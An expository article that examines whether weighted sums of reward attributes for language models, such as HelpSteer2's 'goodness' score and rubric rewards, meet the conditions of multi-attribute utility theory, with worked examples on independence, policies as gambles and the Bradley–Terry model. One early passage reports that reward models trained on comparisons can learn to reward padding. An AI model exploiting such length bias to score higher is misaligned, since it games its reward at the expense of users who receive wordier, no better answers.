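# Do reward attributes for language models meet the requirements of multi-attribute utility theory?

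## What is a multi-attribute reward, and what does decision analysis require of attributes?

A multi-attribute reward combines several ratings of a language model's response into a single score. The ratings may cover factual accuracy, clarity, and length. The developer multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results, and uses the total to train the model.

Sums of this kind are much older than language models. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose between options that differ in several respects, uses them to compare transport schemes and sites for radioactive waste, for example. The branch that deals with such choices is multi-attribute utility theory, which v. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973) illustrated with cars that differ in cost, comfort, prestige and performance. Under this theory, attributes and preferences must meet certain conditions for a weighted sum to rank the options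 as the decision maker would. Reward models use the same sum, so the same conditions apply to them.

Decision analysts distinguish objectives from attributes. An objective is something the decision maker wants, such as a truthful answer. An attribute is a scale, such as a correctness rating from 0 to 4, for scoring how well an option achieves an objective. Machine-learning papers often call an attribute a reward dimension.

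### What a reward model does

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. For many years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also applies a penalty when the language model drifts too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead uses pairs of responses labelled chosen and rejected, and a reward model can supply the labels. A developer can also use the score without further training, by having the language model write a dozen responses to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. In each case the procedure uses only the total score, so a flaw in how the total is calculated directly affects the language model's output.

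Many reward models learn from people's choices between two responses and return one number, which doesn't show what made the better response better. *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the chip maker Nvidia, called this black-box approach "intellectually unsatisfying" and wasteful of data and computing power. It also pointed out that longer responses tend to win comparisons, so a model trained on comparisons can learn to treat length itself as quality and reward padding. If annotators rate verbosity separately, the model can account for length in that score instead of in its measure of quality.

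Separate ratings also let a developer see which attribute raised a score, and they can be used to control a model's responses. With SteerLM, a training method from the same company, the language model learns to match requested attribute levels, so a user can ask for a short, plain answer or a long, technical one.

### HelpSteer2 and its "goodness" score

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) released the successor dataset along with its annotation guidelines. The dataset shows the whole design, from rating scale to training signal. In June 2024, a reward model trained on it ranked first on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, with 92.0% accuracy. That ranking is more than two years old, and HelpSteer2 is no longer the state of the art, but it is still of interest as a documented design.

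The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses to each. Annotators scored every response from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

| Attribute | What annotators judged | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | Misses the essence of what the user wanted | Extremely helpful, fully in the spirit of the prompt |
| Correctness | Accuracy, and coverage of everything the prompt requires | Wholly wrong or irrelevant | Accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
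| Coherence | Clarity and self-consistency | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | Vocabulary and sentence structure | A child can follow it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | Length and detail, given what the prompt calls for | As concise as it can be | Particularly long, wordy or detailed |

Helpfulness, correctness and coherence are rated from bad to good, while complexity and verbosity describe style, with neither end of the scale better in itself. The reward model predicts these five attributes. The guidelines also include a pass-or-fail safety rating, which the model does not predict.

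Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. The team removed non-English prompts and those containing code, because it could not expect the annotators, about 1,000 people in the United States, to judge them. At least three annotators rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response, and the team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most closely. Each annotator scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better response would get a much higher score.

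To build the reward model, Wang and colleagues took an existing language model, Llama 3 70B, and added a layer that outputs five numbers, one per attribute. They trained it to predict the annotators' ratings, and trained a second one on Nvidia's larger Nemotron-4 340B. Unlike pairwise choices, ratings have the advantage of fixing the scale. If a model is trained only on choices between responses to the same prompt, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to its scores leaves every comparison unchanged. A 4 on one prompt may then be a worse response than a 2 on another.

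Most training algorithms need one number and not five. For these Wang and colleagues defined a "goodness" score:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

This is a linear weighted sum, which multiplies each raw attribute score by a fixed weight and adds the results. The total ranges from 0 to 7.6. One point of correctness adds as much as about 1.8 points of coherence, regardless of the response's other qualities.

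In an example from the guidelines, the prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One sample response is a long list of mostly ordinary measures, such as moisturising and mild soap, which breaks off mid-word. Its model ratings are 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness and 4 for coherence, so its goodness is 1.95 + 2.40 + 1.80 = 6.15. The other response describes eczema as a possible sign of a tainted body and soul, and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. Its ratings are 1, 0 and 3, so its goodness is 0.65 + 0 + 1.35 = 2.00. The formula ranks the two correctly, but about two thirds of the bad response's score comes from coherence, and its "fail" on safety does not lower the score because safety has no term in the sum.

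In training, the team applied the formula to the reward model's predictions rather than to human ratings. For one round of DPO, they generated ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts and used the one with the highest goodness as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. For PPO, they used goodness as the reward after subtracting the average for HelpSteer2 responses and dividing by the standard deviation, which changes the units without changing the order of the responses. For SteerLM, which needed no sum, they asked for a 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and a 2 on complexity and verbosity.

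### Where the weights came from

RewardBench consists of 2,985 comparisons. Each has a prompt and two responses, one labelled better and the other worse, and a reward model gets a comparison right if it gives the better response the higher score. Wang and colleagues chose the goodness weights because those weights best separated the better responses from the worse ones on RewardBench prompts. A search for weights to score the 70B reward model on the benchmark produced a longer list that includes the same three numbers. That list also gives complexity a weight of 0.55 and verbosity a weight of −0.4, but goodness omits both attributes.

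A decision analyst would get weights by asking the decision maker. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual from the UK Department for Communities and Local Government for officials who appraise public projects, defines a weight as the value of moving from the bottom to the top of one scale, relative to the same move on another. Analysts call this a swing weight. To find it, they would ask whether the decision maker would rather raise correctness from 0 to 4 or coherence from 0 to 4, and how much more the preferred change is worth. Read as swing weights, the goodness weights imply that the correctness swing is worth about 1.8 times the coherence swing. But the search chose them to make the sum agree most often with RewardBench's labels, without asking anyone how much each swing was worth to them.

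The weights a search finds can differ from how much people value the attributes. If the reward model predicts one attribute badly, the search will tend to shift weight to another that it predicts well, even though people's values haven't changed. The larger reward model offers some evidence of this. It learned from the same ratings as the smaller model, yet the search gave it different weights: 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. Its weight for helpfulness is uncertain because the printed list has ten entries for nine outputs. The most likely explanation is a misprinted decimal point, which would make the weight 0.3, less than half the smaller model's 0.65, although a change of prediction model should not change how much people value helpfulness.

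RewardBench's overall score is the average of four categories. One tests whether a reward model prefers refusals of unsafe requests, and another tests mathematics and code. HelpSteer2 has no safety attribute and excludes code. If the search maximised the overall score, the weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence partly reflect how well those attributes stand in for safety and code quality. The team chose the weights using RewardBench, so the accuracy it reports there is not independent support for them.

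The Department for Communities and Local Government tells its analysts to settle openly whose preferences the sum is meant to represent, because both the scores and the weights reflect somebody's judgement. In HelpSteer2, the scores reflect the judgement of American annotators, and the weights reflect the judgement of whoever labelled the RewardBench pairs. The total may therefore not express the preferences of any single decision maker.

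### Rubric rewards

In 2025 and 2026 much of the work on rewards moved from fixed attributes to rubrics. A rubric is a checklist for one particular prompt, and each item on it is a criterion, for example "tells the user when to seek emergency care". A second language model, the judge, reads the response and decides for each criterion whether the response meets it. The method serves for tasks that have no automatic check, unlike code, which a compiler can test, or mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards in medicine and other fields, gives the standard formula. For a rubric with m criteria,

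R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (the sum of the positive weights)

where sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion i applies to the response and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. A criterion that describes something to avoid has a negative weight. The division puts a response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one at exactly 1, and any total below 0 counts as 0.

An invented rubric for a question about a baby's fever gives 5 points for saying when to seek emergency care, 3 for asking the baby's age, 2 for mentioning fluids, and −4 for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for small children. The score is the point total divided by the 10 positive points available. A response that only says when to seek emergency care scores 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. So does one that asks the age and mentions fluids but omits the emergency advice. A response that does all three and also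 recommends aspirin scores 0.6, higher than either.

This is the same kind of sum as goodness, but the criteria change from prompt to prompt, each criterion has two levels where a HelpSteer2 attribute has five, and the weights come with the rubric instead of from a search over a benchmark. It has the same appeal, since a developer can read the reward criterion by criterion. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most research on rubrics has gone into writing better criteria, while the way of combining them has barely changed. In decision analysis, a criterion is an attribute with two levels, so it must meet the same requirements as any other attribute.

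### Where the requirements come from

*Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (Raiffa, 1969), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, sets out the idea of describing an option by a row of scores, one per attribute. Raiffa was interested in attributes that depend on one another in various ways. He proposed a procedure for listing the relevant attributes by working down a hierarchy from broad aims to particular ones, and took his examples from transport in the north-eastern United States and from medical treatment. The memorandum never came out as a book or article, but it had a long influence. Bouyssou (2006) wrote a commentary on it, *A Proustian experience with an uncut gem*, nearly forty years later.

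Seven years after the memorandum, Raiffa and Ralph Keeney published *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which the Department for Communities and Local Government regards as the breakthrough that made the theory usable in practice. Keeney and Raiffa wanted a set of attributes to be complete (it covers everything that matters), operational (people can use it), decomposable (people can split the evaluation into parts), non-redundant (no value counts twice) and minimal (the list is as short as the other four conditions allow). They also gave procedures for finding out whether attributes are independent, and ways to combine the scores when the attributes are not.

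Those five conditions apply to the set of attributes as a whole. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) complained that analysts give too little thought to choosing each attribute. They listed five properties that each one should have: unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. An attribute is comprehensive if its levels cover every possible outcome for its objective. This is easily confused with completeness, which requires the set to include an attribute for every objective.

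The HelpSteer papers illustrate some of these properties. Complexity is ambiguous because Wang and colleagues described it in 2023 as the intellectual depth of a response, while the annotators of 2024 rated vocabulary and sentence structure under the same name. A response that explains a deep idea in simple words would score differently under the two descriptions. An attribute is direct if its scale measures the objective itself rather than a stand-in. Wang and colleagues told annotators to judge verbosity against what the prompt calls for, so one response may be verbose and another of the same length succinct. But they measured the verbosity of their finished models by the average number of characters. Keeney and Gregory distinguish natural, proxy and constructed attributes. The 0-to-4 verbosity rating is a constructed scale, made up for the purpose, while a character count is a natural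 scale for length but only a proxy for verbosity.

The 2009 manual turns the theory into questions for a working team. It uses the word "criterion" for what decision analysts usually call an attribute. The questions are whether the set of criteria is complete, whether any criterion is superfluous, whether people can judge each option on each criterion, and whether the same effect appears twice. The manual also includes a question about preferences, which a team can't answer by inspecting the list of criteria.

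Five requirements bear most directly on whether a weighted sum of reward attributes can represent what someone wants:

| Requirement | Applies to | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The set of attributes | Does any quality that matters in a response lack an attribute? |
| Measurability | Each attribute | Can a rater tell which level a response reaches, and would other raters choose the same level? |
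| Decomposability | The set of attributes | Can a rater score each attribute without judging the others at the same time? |
| Non-redundancy | The set of attributes | Do two attributes give credit for the same underlying value? |
| Preferential independence | Preferences | Do preferences over some attributes stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the others? |

Measurability covers most of what Keeney and his co-authors mean by "operational", "unambiguous" and "understandable". Minimality is not included here because it affects effort more than validity. An unnecessary attribute takes annotators extra time, but it distorts the total only if it repeats a value that another attribute covers, which violates non-redundancy. The manual gives six to twenty attributes as the usual number, so HelpSteer2's set of five is small by that standard.

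Decomposability and preferential independence are different requirements, and a set of attributes can meet one without the other. Verbosity and correctness are decomposable, because an annotator can see that a response is long without checking its facts. But they may not be preferentially independent. Someone may want a detailed answer when the details are right and a short one when the answer is wrong, in which case the value of verbosity depends on correctness. A weighted sum can't express this, since it gives each point of verbosity the same value in every response. The Department for Communities and Local Government therefore makes independent preferences a condition of every method that adds up weighted scores, "whether they recognise it formally or not".

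## When can preferences be written as a weighted sum?

A weighted sum scores each attribute separately, so it can reproduce a person's preferences only if the attributes are independent in those preferences. The independence required is weaker when a developer uses the sum to pick the best of several finished responses than when they use it to train a model to maximize its average reward.

### Preferential independence

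To test whether a set of attributes is preferentially independent of the others, an analyst asks which of two options a person prefers when the options differ only on attributes in that set. The analyst then changes the levels of the other attributes, in the same way for both options, and asks again. The set is preferentially independent only if the person's answer stays the same.

Preferences about cars can fail this check. In an example from v. Winterfeldt and Fischer, someone prefers a large car to a small one if both have power steering, but may prefer the small one if neither does, because a large car without it is harder to handle. Size is therefore not preferentially independent of power steering. The size, location and rent of an apartment usually pass, since people want more room, a better location and a lower rent regardless of the other two attributes.

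Attributes are mutually independent if every subset of them, including pairs and larger groups, is independent of the rest. This is a stronger condition than each attribute being independent on its own, as the same two researchers found when they ranked places to live. Their three attributes were whether the home was a farm or a city apartment, whether the drive to work took 20 minutes or an hour, and whether fast public transport was nearby.

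| Rank | With fast transport | Without fast transport |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farm, 20 minutes | Farm, 20 minutes |
| 2 | Farm, 1 hour | Apartment, 20 minutes |
| 3 | Apartment, 20 minutes | Farm, 1 hour |
| 4 | Apartment, 1 hour | Apartment, 1 hour |

They always preferred the farm to the apartment, the short drive to the long one, and fast transport to none, so each attribute is preferentially independent of the other two. But home and drive as a pair are not preferentially independent of transport. They preferred a farm an hour away to an apartment 20 minutes away when fast transport was nearby, but preferred the apartment when it wasn't.

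No additive value function can reproduce these rankings. Such a function would add a value f for the home, g for the drive and h for the transport. The ranking with fast transport requires

f(farm) + g(1 hour) + h(transport) > f(apartment) + g(20 minutes) + h(transport)

and the ranking without it requires the opposite inequality, with h(no transport) on both sides. The h terms cancel, so f(farm) + g(1 hour) would have to be both larger and smaller than f(apartment) + g(20 minutes). The same cancellation works for any additive function and any subset of attributes. Mutual preferential independence is therefore necessary for an additive value function.

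An analyst who examines each attribute alone can easily miss a failure of preferential independence. Suppose a reader always likes a response better if it is more accurate, more detailed, or gives sources. If both responses give sources, the reader may prefer a detailed response with a small error to a brief one without errors, since the error is easy to catch. Without sources, the same reader may prefer the brief one. The trade-off between accuracy and detail then depends on whether the responses give sources, so the pair is not preferentially independent of sources, even though the reader always prefers more of each.

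### From independence to an additive value function

The converse also holds, under some further conditions. Debreu (2013), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, a reissue of a paper from 1960, used one mathematical result for three settings: gambles, choices that vary at random, and options that consist of independent factors. An option with several attributes belongs to the last of these settings. In 1971 Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave a second version of the theorem with different technical conditions. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, state that version for three or more attributes. It assumes the following:

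- The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Every attribute matters, so that for each one some change of level makes a difference when the others stay fixed.
- Preferences are solvable. If an option is worse than a target at one level of an attribute and better at another level, some level of that attribute makes it exactly as good as the target.
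- Preferences are Archimedean, which means that no difference in value is infinitely large compared with another. Steps of equal value, however small, add up to any given difference if there are enough of them.

If preferences meet these conditions and are mutually preferentially independent, there are functions v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, one per attribute, such that the person finds response x at least as good as response y exactly when

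v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂) + … + vₙ(yₙ)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the levels of the two responses on attribute i.

Solvability rules out strict priorities. If safety has strict priority over helpfulness, no level of helpfulness can make a slightly less safe response exactly as good as a safer one.

Debreu assumed continuity instead of the solvability and Archimedean conditions. Roughly, this means the scales have no gaps, and a tiny change in a response never causes a jump in its quality. Krantz and his co-authors showed that their conditions hold wherever Debreu's do, and in some other cases. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) completes the comparison by proving that the additive function is continuous whenever the preferences are.

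With only two attributes, independence is too weak. The only subsets to check are the single attributes, so the check establishes which levels of each are better and nothing about the rate at which people trade one attribute for the other. The theorem then needs an extra condition, such as the Thomsen condition. For correctness and coherence, written in that order, one instance of it runs as follows. Suppose a rater finds (0, 1) as good as (1, 0), and (1, 2) as good as (2, 1). An additive function then requires

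v₁(0) + v₂(1) = v₁(1) + v₂(0)

v₁(1) + v₂(2) = v₁(2) + v₂(1)

Adding the two equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves v₁(0) + v₂(2) = v₁(2) + v₂(0). So if the rater has an additive value function, they must find (0, 2) as good as (2, 0). If they instead prefer the correct but incoherent response (2, 0), they have no additive value function, even if they always prefer more correctness and more coherence.

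Solvability often fails on rating scales with few levels. HelpSteer2's annotators could choose only whole numbers from 0 to 4, and a rubric criterion has just two levels, so often no level makes two responses equally preferred. Without solvability, mutual preferential independence no longer guarantees an additive function. Mathematicians have found necessary and sufficient conditions for finite scales, but according to Wakker they form an infinite list, with no straightforward way to test them. Independence checks on a rubric can therefore rule out a sum but can't establish that one exists. HelpSteer2's reward model fits the theorem's assumptions better than the annotators' ratings do, because it predicts decimal numbers.

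### How many checks are necessary

Five attributes have 30 subsets to check, not counting the empty set and the full set. The economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that far fewer checks are enough. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) restates the result. If two sets of attributes overlap, neither contains the other, and each is preferentially independent of the attributes outside it, then so are their union, their intersection, the part of each outside the other, and those two parts together.

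For example, suppose the pairs {correctness, coherence} and {coherence, verbosity} both pass. Then their intersection, coherence, passes alone. Correctness and verbosity, which each appear in only one pair, pass both separately and together. The union of the two pairs, which contains all three attributes, also passes.

An analyst can chain overlapping sets, so four pairs are enough for HelpSteer2's five attributes: helpfulness with correctness, correctness with coherence, coherence with complexity, and complexity with verbosity. If each pair is preferentially independent of the other attributes, so are all 30 subsets. Each check is fairly easy for the person, who trades off only two attributes, but it takes several questions because their preferences must stay the same at every fixed level of the other three.

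### Why a linear weighted sum needs straight functions

The theorem gives an additive value function whose component functions vᵢ may be curved. In a linear weighted sum like HelpSteer2's goodness score, each vᵢ is a weight times the raw score, so an increase in correctness from 0 to 1 must be worth the same as an increase from 3 to 4.

Suppose a rater values the first point of correctness (from 0 to 1) at 4 units, the last point (from 3 to 4) at 1 unit, and every point of coherence at 1 unit. If responses are scored as (correctness, coherence), the rater prefers (1, 0) to (0, 3), because the first point of correctness is worth more than three points of coherence. The rater also prefers (3, 3) to (4, 0), because the last point of correctness is worth less than three points of coherence. In a linear weighted sum with weights w₁ and w₂, the first preference requires w₁ > 3w₂ and the second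 requires w₁ < 3w₂. No weights satisfy both, even though the rater's preferences are additive.

A developer can't avoid this by looking for another additive function in which each vᵢ is a straight line. Under the theorem's conditions, the vᵢ are unique except for their units and starting points, as Abdellaoui and Gonzales explain. Any other set of functions that represents the same preferences comes from multiplying every vᵢ by the same positive number and adding a constant to each, which can't make a curved vᵢ straight.

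They also describe how to find the function's shape. The analyst chooses a fixed improvement in one attribute, say from 0 to 1 on coherence, and asks what level correctness would have to reach from 0 for the rise to be worth exactly as much. If the answer is 0.5, the analyst asks the same question starting from 0.5, then from the next answer, and so on. Each step has the same value because it is worth the same improvement in coherence. If the answers are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the function is linear over this range. If they are 0.5, 1.2, 2.3 and 4, it flattens towards the top, and a linear weighted sum overvalues gains in correctness there.

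Rubric criteria with two levels avoid the problem because a straight line fits any two points. The problem is worst for an attribute whose best level lies in the middle. If a response can be too short or too long, no single weight on verbosity, positive or negative, will favour the right length.

### Preferences over gambles

All the conditions so far concern preferences between responses whose attribute levels are known. Reinforcement learning instead compares policies, each of which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A policy is therefore a gamble over responses, and training favours the policy with the highest expected reward, the average of the responses' rewards weighted by their probabilities.

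The standard justification for ranking gambles by an average is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the 1940s. If a person's preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles as the person does. The first two axioms are that the person can compare any two gambles and that the comparisons are transitive. The third is continuity, and the fourth is called independence, although it has nothing to do with attributes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that if a coin toss decides between a gamble and a fixed alternative, the alternative must not affect which gamble the person prefers. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) adds that the utility function is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant.

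Defences of reward maximisation in general also usually start from this theorem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relates it to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), the four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened, but a reward that depends only on the latest step needs another axiom. A reward model that scores a complete response takes the whole response as input, so the four axioms are enough.

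None of this makes the utility function additive across attributes. That depends on two further kinds of independence.

An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences over gambles on it do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. In a counterexample from v. Winterfeldt and Fischer, someone chooses between $15 for certain and a gamble with equal chances of winning $100 and losing $50. If a colour television comes with both choices, the person takes the gamble, because the television would be a consolation for a loss. Without the television, the person takes the $15. Money is preferentially independent of the television, because the person always prefers more money, with or without a television. But it is not utility independent, because the person's willingness to risk money depends on the television.

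Utility independence implies preferential independence, because a guaranteed outcome is a gamble with probability 1. The television example shows that the converse is false.

Attributes are additively independent if preferences over gambles depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels, not on which levels occur together. In an example from v. Winterfeldt and Fischer, one gamble offers equal chances of a 1973 Porsche with $4,000 and a 1961 Volkswagen with little or no money. The other offers equal chances of the Porsche with little or no money and the Volkswagen with $4,000. Each car and each sum of money has a probability of one half in both gambles, but most people would prefer the second, which gives them something fairly good either way.

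People may also want good levels of different attributes to occur together. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives the example of a person whose utility is 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone, and 0 for neither. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the expected utility is (5 + 2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2. If the person has equal chances of both and neither, it is 2.5. Health and wealth are not additively independent, because the expected utility differs even though each has a probability of one half in both cases. They are still utility independent, because a higher chance of either one is better whether or not the person has the other.

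A utility function is a sum of one function per attribute if and only if the attributes are additively independent. A weighted sum can therefore represent preferences over policies only if the attributes meet this condition.

### The additive and multiplicative forms

If additive independence fails but utility independence holds, the utility function still has a simple form. For three or more attributes, the theorem in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) requires one attribute to be utility independent of all the others and to form a preferentially independent pair with each of them. For HelpSteer2's five attributes, an analyst could choose correctness as that attribute, then check four pairs for preferential independence and one set of gambles for utility independence. For two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other.

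The utility function u is then either additive,

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

or multiplicative,

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

which mathematicians abbreviate to 1 + ku = Π(1 + k·kᵢ·uᵢ). Here uᵢ is the utility of the level reached on attribute i, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and u also runs from 0 to 1. The constant kᵢ is the utility of an option that is at its best on attribute i and at its worst on all the others. If the kᵢ add up to 1, the function is additive. If they add up to less than 1, k is positive, and if they add up to more than 1, k lies between −1 and 0.

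The derivation for two attributes is short. Let 0 stand for the worst level of each, with u(0, 0) = 0. Because the first attribute is utility independent, its gambles have the same order whatever the level of the second. By the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, changing x₂ can only multiply the utility of x₁ by a positive number and add a constant:

u(x₁, x₂) = a(x₂) × u(x₁, 0) + u(0, x₂)

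The same reasoning for the second attribute gives

u(x₁, x₂) = c(x₁) × u(0, x₂) + u(x₁, 0)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and rearranging gives

[a(x₂) − 1] ÷ u(0, x₂) = [c(x₁) − 1] ÷ u(x₁, 0)

as long as neither attribute is at a level with zero utility. The left side depends only on x₂ and the right side only on x₁, so both must equal a constant, k. Substituting a(x₂) = 1 + k·u(0, x₂) into the first equation, and writing k₁u₁ for u(x₁, 0) and k₂u₂ for u(0, x₂), gives

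u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + kk₁k₂u₁u₂

When both attributes are at their best, u = u₁ = u₂ = 1, so k = [1 − (k₁ + k₂)] ÷ (k₁k₂). If k is positive, the attributes are complements, and improving one adds more utility when the other is good; if k is negative, they are substitutes, and it adds less.

The multiplicative form needs no more information than the additive one, since both use n single-attribute functions and n constants. People without mathematical training can also complete the checks. For his doctoral thesis, Keeney studied the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The attributes were how often the hospital ran short and how much blood went out of date. He confirmed that they were utility independent and derived a function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well.

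If each attribute is utility independent on its own but groups of attributes are not, the utility function takes a more general form. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, write it as a sum with one term for every non-empty subset of attributes, so five attributes need up to 31 constants. Yntema and Klem used this form in an early application to describe how safe twenty US Air Force pilots considered various landing conditions. They had to assess eight constants for each pilot, even with only three attributes (cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel).

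### Two policies that a weighted sum can't tell apart

Take two attributes, accuracy and clarity, with k₁ = k₂ = 0.3. A response that is accurate but unclear, or clear but inaccurate, then has a utility of only 0.3. The interaction constant is k = (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.09 ≈ 4.44, so that kk₁k₂ = 0.4 and

u = 0.3u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.4u₁u₂

Policy A is equally likely to produce a response that is accurate and clear, (1, 1), or one that is neither, (0, 0). Its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Policy B is equally likely to produce a response that is accurate but unclear, (1, 0), or one that is clear but inaccurate, (0, 1). Its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the person prefers policy A.

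Policies A and B are each accurate half the time and clear half the time, so an additive function with weights w₁ and w₂ gives both an expected value of (w₁ + w₂) ÷ 2, whatever the weights are. Using a curved function for each attribute doesn't change this, because the sum still depends on each attribute separately. Reinforcement learning with such a reward therefore would not favor policy A over policy B.

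If k₁ = k₂ = 0.7, one good quality provides most of the utility, and u = 0.7u₁ + 0.7u₂ − 0.4u₁u₂. Policy A still has an expected utility of 0.5, but policy B now has 0.7. The additive function again rates them equal.

The failure disappears when the task is to rank fixed responses. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.3, taking the logarithm of the multiplicative form gives

v = ln(1 + 1.33u₁) + ln(1 + 1.33u₂)

which is additive. Since the logarithm always increases, v puts every pair of responses in the same order as u. The difference lies in the distances. With u, a response with one good quality is 30% of the way from the worst response to the best. With v it is exactly halfway, at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.69, so both policies have an expected v of 0.85. An additive function can therefore rank every response correctly and still fail to rank the policies.

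A plan can even have a higher average score on every attribute and a lower expected utility. Ha and Haddawy give an example in which utility is the product of two attribute scores. One plan leads to scores of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The other leads to each of those with probability ¼ and to (⅓, ⅓) with probability ½. The first plan has the higher average on both attributes, at 1/2 against 5/12. But its expected utility is 0, because one score is always 0, while the other plan's is 1/18. A developer who compared two models by their average accuracy and average clarity could likewise choose the worse one. Ha and Haddawy prove that this can't happen if the utility function is additive, or if the attributes vary independently under both plans.

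### When the order of responses is enough

Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks the responses. If a developer keeps the best of a dozen responses, any change to the scores that preserves their order leads to the same choice. The same is true when a reward model labels the chosen and rejected responses for DPO. In these cases, a weighted sum requires an additive value function that is linear in each attribute, but it does not require additive independence.

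PPO, by contrast, maximises expected reward. If the policy could give the best response to every prompt with certainty, the order of responses would again be enough. In practice, the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the probability spread over many responses. The model also uses the same parameters for all prompts, so improving it on some prompts can make it worse on others. Training therefore selects among imperfect policies, and the distances between scores affect which one it selects. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* lists reliable comparison of suboptimal policies as one of the main advantages of expected utility theory, but the comparison is reliable only if the utility function is right.

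The expected reward is also an average over prompts. Even a model that always gives the same response to the same prompt is a gamble when the next prompt is unknown. One model may answer half its users perfectly and fail the rest, while another gives every user a response with one good quality and one bad one. An additive reward may rate these two models equal, as it does policies A and B.

### What the Bradley–Terry model adds

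The usual way to turn choices between two responses into scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, it gives the probability that a person chooses A as

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, only differences between rewards matter. Doubling every reward doubles the differences and so changes the probabilities, which makes the model stricter about the scale than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is:

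| Use of the score | Changes to the score that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Ranking responses | Any change that preserves the order |
| Ranking policies by expected utility | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant |
| Predicting choice probabilities with Bradley–Terry | Adding a constant |

If the reward is also a weighted sum, each extra point of an attribute must multiply the odds of a choice by a fixed factor. With goodness as the reward, one more point of correctness adds 0.8, which multiplies the odds by e^0.8, or about 2.2. This would raise a 50% chance of being chosen to 69% and a 90% chance to 95%, whatever the response's other qualities. Preferential independence requires only that the direction of preference stays the same.

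The unit of reward comes from the randomness in people's choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model by assuming, among other things, that this randomness follows a logistic distribution with a scale of exactly 1. If careful annotators choose the better of two responses 95% of the time, Bradley–Terry gives a reward difference of 2.9. If hurried annotators choose the same response 70% of the time, it gives a difference of 0.8, even though that response is better by the same amount in both cases.

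Choice probabilities can also fail to show how much better one response is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) compares two pairs of responses. The responses in the first pair differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two improvements equal importance. Even unlimited data would not fix this, and real datasets usually have only one comparison for each pair of responses. When people rated the size of the improvements directly, the Bradley–Terry scores predicted their ratings poorly.

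The choice data also don't determine which quantity to average. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the Bradley-Terry model's use in this field to an older rule of Luce and Shepard, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its utility. The utility in that rule is e^r, where r is the reward. Suppose one policy produces rewards of 0 and 4 with equal chance and another always produces 2.5. The second policy has the higher average reward, 2.5 against 2, but the first has the higher average e^r, about 28 against 12. Reward and e^r describe the same choices between pairs of responses, so those choices can't show which policy people would prefer.

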